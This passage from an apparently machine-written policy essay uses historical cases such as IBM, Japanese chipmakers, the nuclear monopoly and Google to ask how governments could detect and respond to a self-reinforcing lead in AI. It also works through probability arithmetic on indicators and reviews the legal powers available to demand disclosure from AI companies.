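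Rivals had found cheaper ways to make the same product. By 1997, the American company Micron had shrunk one standard memory chip to a fifth of the area of the version NEC presented in 1991, so it could cut many more chips from each slice of silicon. South Korea's Samsung overtook Japanese companies in starting production of new generations of chips. Japanese companies still presented much more research at the leading technical conferences than Micron did, so anyone judging by the number of research papers would have picked the wrong winner.

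Demand also shifted to personal computers, which drove the market in the 1990s, and Japanese manufacturers missed the change, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. American companies were strong in the microprocessors those computers needed. The US government had negotiated a trade agreement with Japan in 1986, and the Pentagon's advisers had proposed spending about $200 million a year on joint manufacturing research. But Langlois and Steinmueller attribute most of the American recovery to skills the companies already had, and think luck mattered at least as much as strategy.

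The panel was wrong about Japan's lead, but its fear of dependence looks more reasonable now that Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced logic chips.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had the only atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, and many Americans expected the monopoly to last much longer. According to War on the Rocks, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, and President Truman thought it never would. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) came closer, but by July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and they repeated that estimate five days before the first Soviet test.

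The analysts had evidence that should have shortened their estimate. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes reports that a factory in East Germany was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The factory shipped more in a week than the United States produced in a year, and nobody needed so much for any other purpose. But the analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys and believed the Soviet Union didn't have enough ore to make that much uranium, so they concluded that the programme must be going badly. The surveys had missed usable deposits in the Ural Mountains.

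Diffusion and a huge effort by the Soviet state ended the American atomic monopoly. Soviet scientists learned from spies, American publications and captured German experts, and they knew from the start that a bomb could work. American control of foreign uranium and limits on equipment exports delayed them less than the analysts expected. Owning atomic bombs also did little to help the United States improve its technology faster than the Soviet Union could copy it. The monopoly was therefore a large first-mover advantage without a strong feedback loop.

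### Google in search

Observers made the opposite mistake with Google. Wu recalls a common belief in the 2000s and 2010s that no technology company could dominate for long, since IBM, AOL and MySpace had all fallen. In January 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) closed an investigation into Google's search results without suing.

Fortune (2025) reports that the Justice Department sued Google in 2020 and that Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had maintained an illegal monopoly. Google had paid phone makers such as Apple to make it the default search engine. According to evidence at the trial, these payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021. The arrangement was self-reinforcing because default placement brought searches, searches brought advertising revenue and data, and the revenue paid for the next year's placement. Even a rival with an equally good search engine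 could not easily get the same placement.

When Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025, no rival had taken a significant share from Google. He still declined to break up the company, writing that generative AI "changed the course of this case", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). Chatbots may weaken Google's dominance as small computers weakened IBM's, but Google makes one of the leading chatbots itself, so it may lead the new market too.

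### Which signs separated Google from the others?

| Sign | IBM, 1969 | Japan, 1987 | United States, 1946 | Google, about 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high share | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Investment that rivals seemed unable to match | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals able to copy the product | Increasingly | Yes | Yes | Not at a competitive scale |
| Demand moving to a different product | Yes | Yes | No | No |
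| What mattered most | New markets and imitation; effect of the lawsuit disputed | New markets and imitation | Diffusion | Feedback and illegal exclusion |
| Time until the lead was clearly broken | About 15 years | About 10 years | 3 years | Not yet broken |

Market share and investment looked similar in all four cases, so an observer couldn't have used them to predict which lead would last. Copying by rivals and demand for new kinds of products were better predictors. For AI, this supports measuring how quickly followers catch up and watching for products that could make today's leading models less important, such as small models that run on a phone.

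Four cases can't establish a rule. Even if they were a random sample, three lost leads out of four would be consistent with anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent of such leads ending. They aren't a random sample, because people remember and write most about the most dramatic leaders. Governments intervened in most of these cases, so nobody knows how long the leads would have lasted otherwise. None of the four leaders had a product that could do much of the research for its successor.

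### What one signal is worth

Even a good indicator gives many false alarms if supercompetitors are rare. Suppose that 5 percent of leading firms are on a supercompetitor trajectory, and that an indicator flags 80 percent of them but also 20 percent of ordinary leaders. Among 1,000 leaders, it would flag 40 of the 50 firms on the trajectory and 190 of the 950 ordinary leaders. Only 40 of the 230 flagged firms, about 17 percent, would be on the trajectory.

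Reducing false alarms helps more than detecting more real cases. If the indicator caught all 50 real cases, the probability after a signal would rise only to 21 percent. If it still caught 40 but gave false alarms for just 2 percent of ordinary leaders, the probability would rise to 68 percent. The probability also depends on what share of leaders are on the trajectory to self-reinforcing dominance. If 1 percent were, one signal from the original indicator would raise the probability to about 4 percent. If 20 percent were, the same signal would raise it to 50 percent. The history of technology gives little help in choosing among these starting figures.

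More signals help if they are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one indicator doesn't make a false alarm from another more likely.

| Evidence | Probability that the leader is on the trajectory |
|---|---|
| No indicator checked yet | 5% |
| One signal | 17% |
| Two independent signals | 46% |
| Three independent signals | 77% |
| Two signals that usually appear together | 19% |

The last row assumes that the second indicator also flags 90 percent of the real supercompetitors and 80 percent of the ordinary leaders that the first one flagged. That leaves 36 of the 40 real cases and 152 of the 190 false alarms, so the second signal adds almost no information.

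#### Several indicators, one boom

Many popular indicators of AI dominance rise together because investors are spending heavily on AI. A laboratory's rented compute, its cloud supplier's new data centres, new power contracts and Nvidia's sales may all reflect the same money, so they aren't four separate signs of a growing lead. All four would also rise if every laboratory were expanding at the same rate.

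Comparing the leader with its rivals removes much of this effect. Using indicators that fail for different reasons also helps. A measure of research speed may be wrong because a laboratory tunes its models to the tests, while a measure of customer loyalty may be wrong because customers have signed annual contracts. If both suggest that the leader is extending its lead, a shared error is less likely to be the cause. A fall in investment would be a useful test, because an advantage that kept growing would need an explanation other than rising investment.

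For whole economies, the economist Phil Trammell described a different indicator in an interview with Epoch AI. It is the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, added up across the whole supply chain. If workers across all stages received a total of $50 from the price of a $100 chip, the capital share would be 50 percent, ignoring taxes. A share near 100 percent would mean that chips could be made almost without people. Trammell finds that the share for semiconductors has stayed at about half.

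This indicator doesn't depend on AI test scores, but a boom can distort it as well. If chips become scarce and Nvidia's profits rise, the capital share rises even though no factory has become more automated. The detailed American data appear only every five years. If AI software improved rapidly before factories changed, the indicator would miss the most important period.

### What outsiders can't see

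Outsiders can observe prices, public models, new data centres and the accounts of listed companies. They usually can't observe how good a laboratory's private models are, how fast its research is moving, how it divides its compute between research and customers, or what its contracts forbid. This hidden information would show most directly whether a lead is reinforcing itself.

Secrecy makes the absence of a signal less reassuring. With the indicator above, the absence of a signal lowers the probability from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent. If leaders keep their best models private and the indicator detects only 30 percent of real cases, the probability falls only to 4.4 percent.

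The CIA's mistake suggests that when a trusted estimate makes new evidence seem impossible, analysts should recheck the estimate before dismissing the evidence. China's heavy use of AI doesn't match its recorded compute, which is a good reason to recheck the records.

### Who can demand the missing figures?

In December 2026, several authorities can require AI companies to provide information, but most of them collect it for other purposes.

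| Who can ask | What they can obtain | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the EU's AI Act | Technical documents on general-purpose models, including training compute; access for testing | Few data on sales, contracts or models used only inside a company |
| Competition authorities | Contracts, sales figures and internal documents | Investigations are slow and mostly confidential |
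| California and New York, under their AI safety laws | Safety plans and reports of serious incidents | The laws concern catastrophic risks, not market position |
| Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Whatever the companies agree to show | The arrangements are voluntary |

#### Safety rules

The AI Act comes closest to providing a useful measure of concentration. Developers must document how much compute they used to train each general-purpose model, and must notify the Commission when a model passes a compute threshold. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It could use the documents to calculate each developer's share of training compute and publish the overall concentration without naming developers. But the duties mainly cover models that a company puts on the European market, so a laboratory might not have to report a much better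 model that it uses only for its own research.

American state laws require less of this information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Such a summary may indicate that a powerful private model exists, but not how far ahead of rivals it is. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Registration can help show how many large developers there are, but a count doesn't distinguish a leader from a distant follower.

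Illinois's SB 315 is also a safety measure. A developer could comply with any of these state laws while its lead over rivals doubled every year. Legislators would have to add questions about compute, research speed and the delay between finishing a model and releasing it to make the laws useful for detecting a supercompetitor.

#### Competition powers

Competition authorities can get closer to the answer because they can order companies to provide information. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships, using a power that doesn't require it to suspect a violation. Its staff published their findings a year later. The findings helped explain how cloud companies gain influence over AI laboratories, but a year is too slow for tracking the lead in AI models, which typically changes hands several times in that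 period. The largest platforms must also tell the European Commission when they plan to buy other digital companies, but many AI partnerships don't involve buying a whole company.

Internal documents can also become less candid, and so less useful to an authority, once a company expects an investigation. Wu reports that during the IBM case, the company's lawyers controlled what executives could say in meetings. Staff could discuss IBM's market share only in meaningless terms, such as its share of a word processor market that included pencils and paper. Figures from suppliers and customers are harder for the leader to control than its own documents.

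#### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Evaluators with enough access could measure private models and research speed, which no public index can do. METR's study of Anthropic did both, although Anthropic kept much of the evidence private.

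To compare companies, evaluators would need to ask each one the same questions and test its best private model the same way. They could give the full results to a public authority in confidence and publish only whether the leader's advantage was growing.

Stock-market rules have produced some of the best data so far. Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed its computing commitments and costs because investors needed to judge the risk. The company will have to keep publishing accounts if it remains listed, which a laboratory that stays private doesn't have to do.

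### The cost of acting too early or too late

Acting against a leader that would have faded anyway can do harm. The IBM case lasted 13 years and cost the company several hundred million dollars in legal fees, according to Time. Levy and Weizer argue in *System Error* that it also raised computer prices. Their argument is plausible because a company accused of crushing its rivals may hesitate to cut prices, and a Justice Department official later said the suit had probably made IBM compete less aggressively. But the same hesitation supports Wu's argument that the suit left room for new companies. Whether customers gained overall depends on how much of the software industry's growth the suit made possible, and nobody can measure that precisely.

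A false alarm can also provoke rival countries. A government that wrongly believes another country is about to pull away may cut off that country's supply of chips and so speed up its search for substitutes, as American export controls did in China. If the government threatened sabotage instead, its mistake could lead to a military crisis.

Waiting is also risky. More than five years passed between the lawsuit against Google and the final judgment on remedies in December 2025, which set up a six-year framework but did not break up the company (Winston & Strawn, 2025). Critics quoted by MLex think the judgment leaves an entrenched monopolist in place, while Google says competition is already intense (Mulholland, 2025). Google and the Justice Department have both appealed. If an AI leader's advantage grew as quickly as the fastest leads in Sytsma's simulations, rivals could be too far behind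 to catch up before such a case ended. His results also suggest that late intervention does little if AI is improving itself.

### A response in stages

A government doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and breaking up the leader. It can set a lower standard of evidence for measures that do little damage if it is wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the leader is on a supercompetitor trajectory, *L* the loss that a measure would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the measure if it isn't. Acting is better than waiting when *p* × *L* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*, or:

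p > C / (C + L)

Suppose an order to disclose information causes a loss of 1 unit if the alarm is false and prevents a loss of 9 if it is real. The government should issue the order if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds 10 percent. One signal puts that probability at 17 percent, which is enough. A ban on exclusive computing contracts might cause a loss of 10 if the alarm is false and prevent a loss of 30 if it is real. The threshold would then be 25 percent, and two independent signals would justify the ban. For a break-up, if those losses are 60 and 40, the probability must exceed 60 percent, which requires three signals.

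These values are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but the calculation also shows how waiting can remove the chance to act. Suppose the leader became more entrenched while the government waited for the third signal, and a break-up would then prevent a loss of only 10. The threshold would rise to 86 percent, and three signals, at 77 percent, would no longer justify a break-up. Making a measure easier to reverse lowers the threshold. If the government could halve the harm from a mistaken break-up to 30 while still preventing a loss of 40, the threshold would fall to 43 percent and two signals would be enough.

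| Stage | Evidence needed | Response to a company | Response to a country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | None | Regular, confidential reports from every large developer | Independent estimates of chips, electricity and industrial growth |
| Investigate | One sign that the leader is gaining on its rivals | Compulsory requests for contracts; tests of private models | Shared intelligence; checks for hidden computing capacity |
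| Protect the rivals' ability to respond | Two signs with different causes | Limits on exclusive contracts and on buying competitors | Alternative suppliers, stockpiles and joint research |
| Restrain the leader | Three such signs, and well-funded rivals that still can't catch up | Access for rivals to essential inputs, or a break-up | Coordinated export controls |

The early stages can achieve much on their own. IBM decided to sell its software separately before the Justice Department filed its suit. The joint research that the Pentagon's advisers proposed in 1987 would have helped American chipmakers whether or not Japan kept its lead. Strengthening followers also provokes less retaliation than weakening the leader.

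Each restriction should expire after a set period unless new evidence supports it, so that one prompted by a false alarm doesn't last for 13 years. The government should also prepare for the next stage before it has the evidence to begin it. If a law to limit exclusive contracts would take 18 months to pass, legislators need to start work when the first signal appears. The government can leave the law unused if later evidence shows that rivals are catching up.
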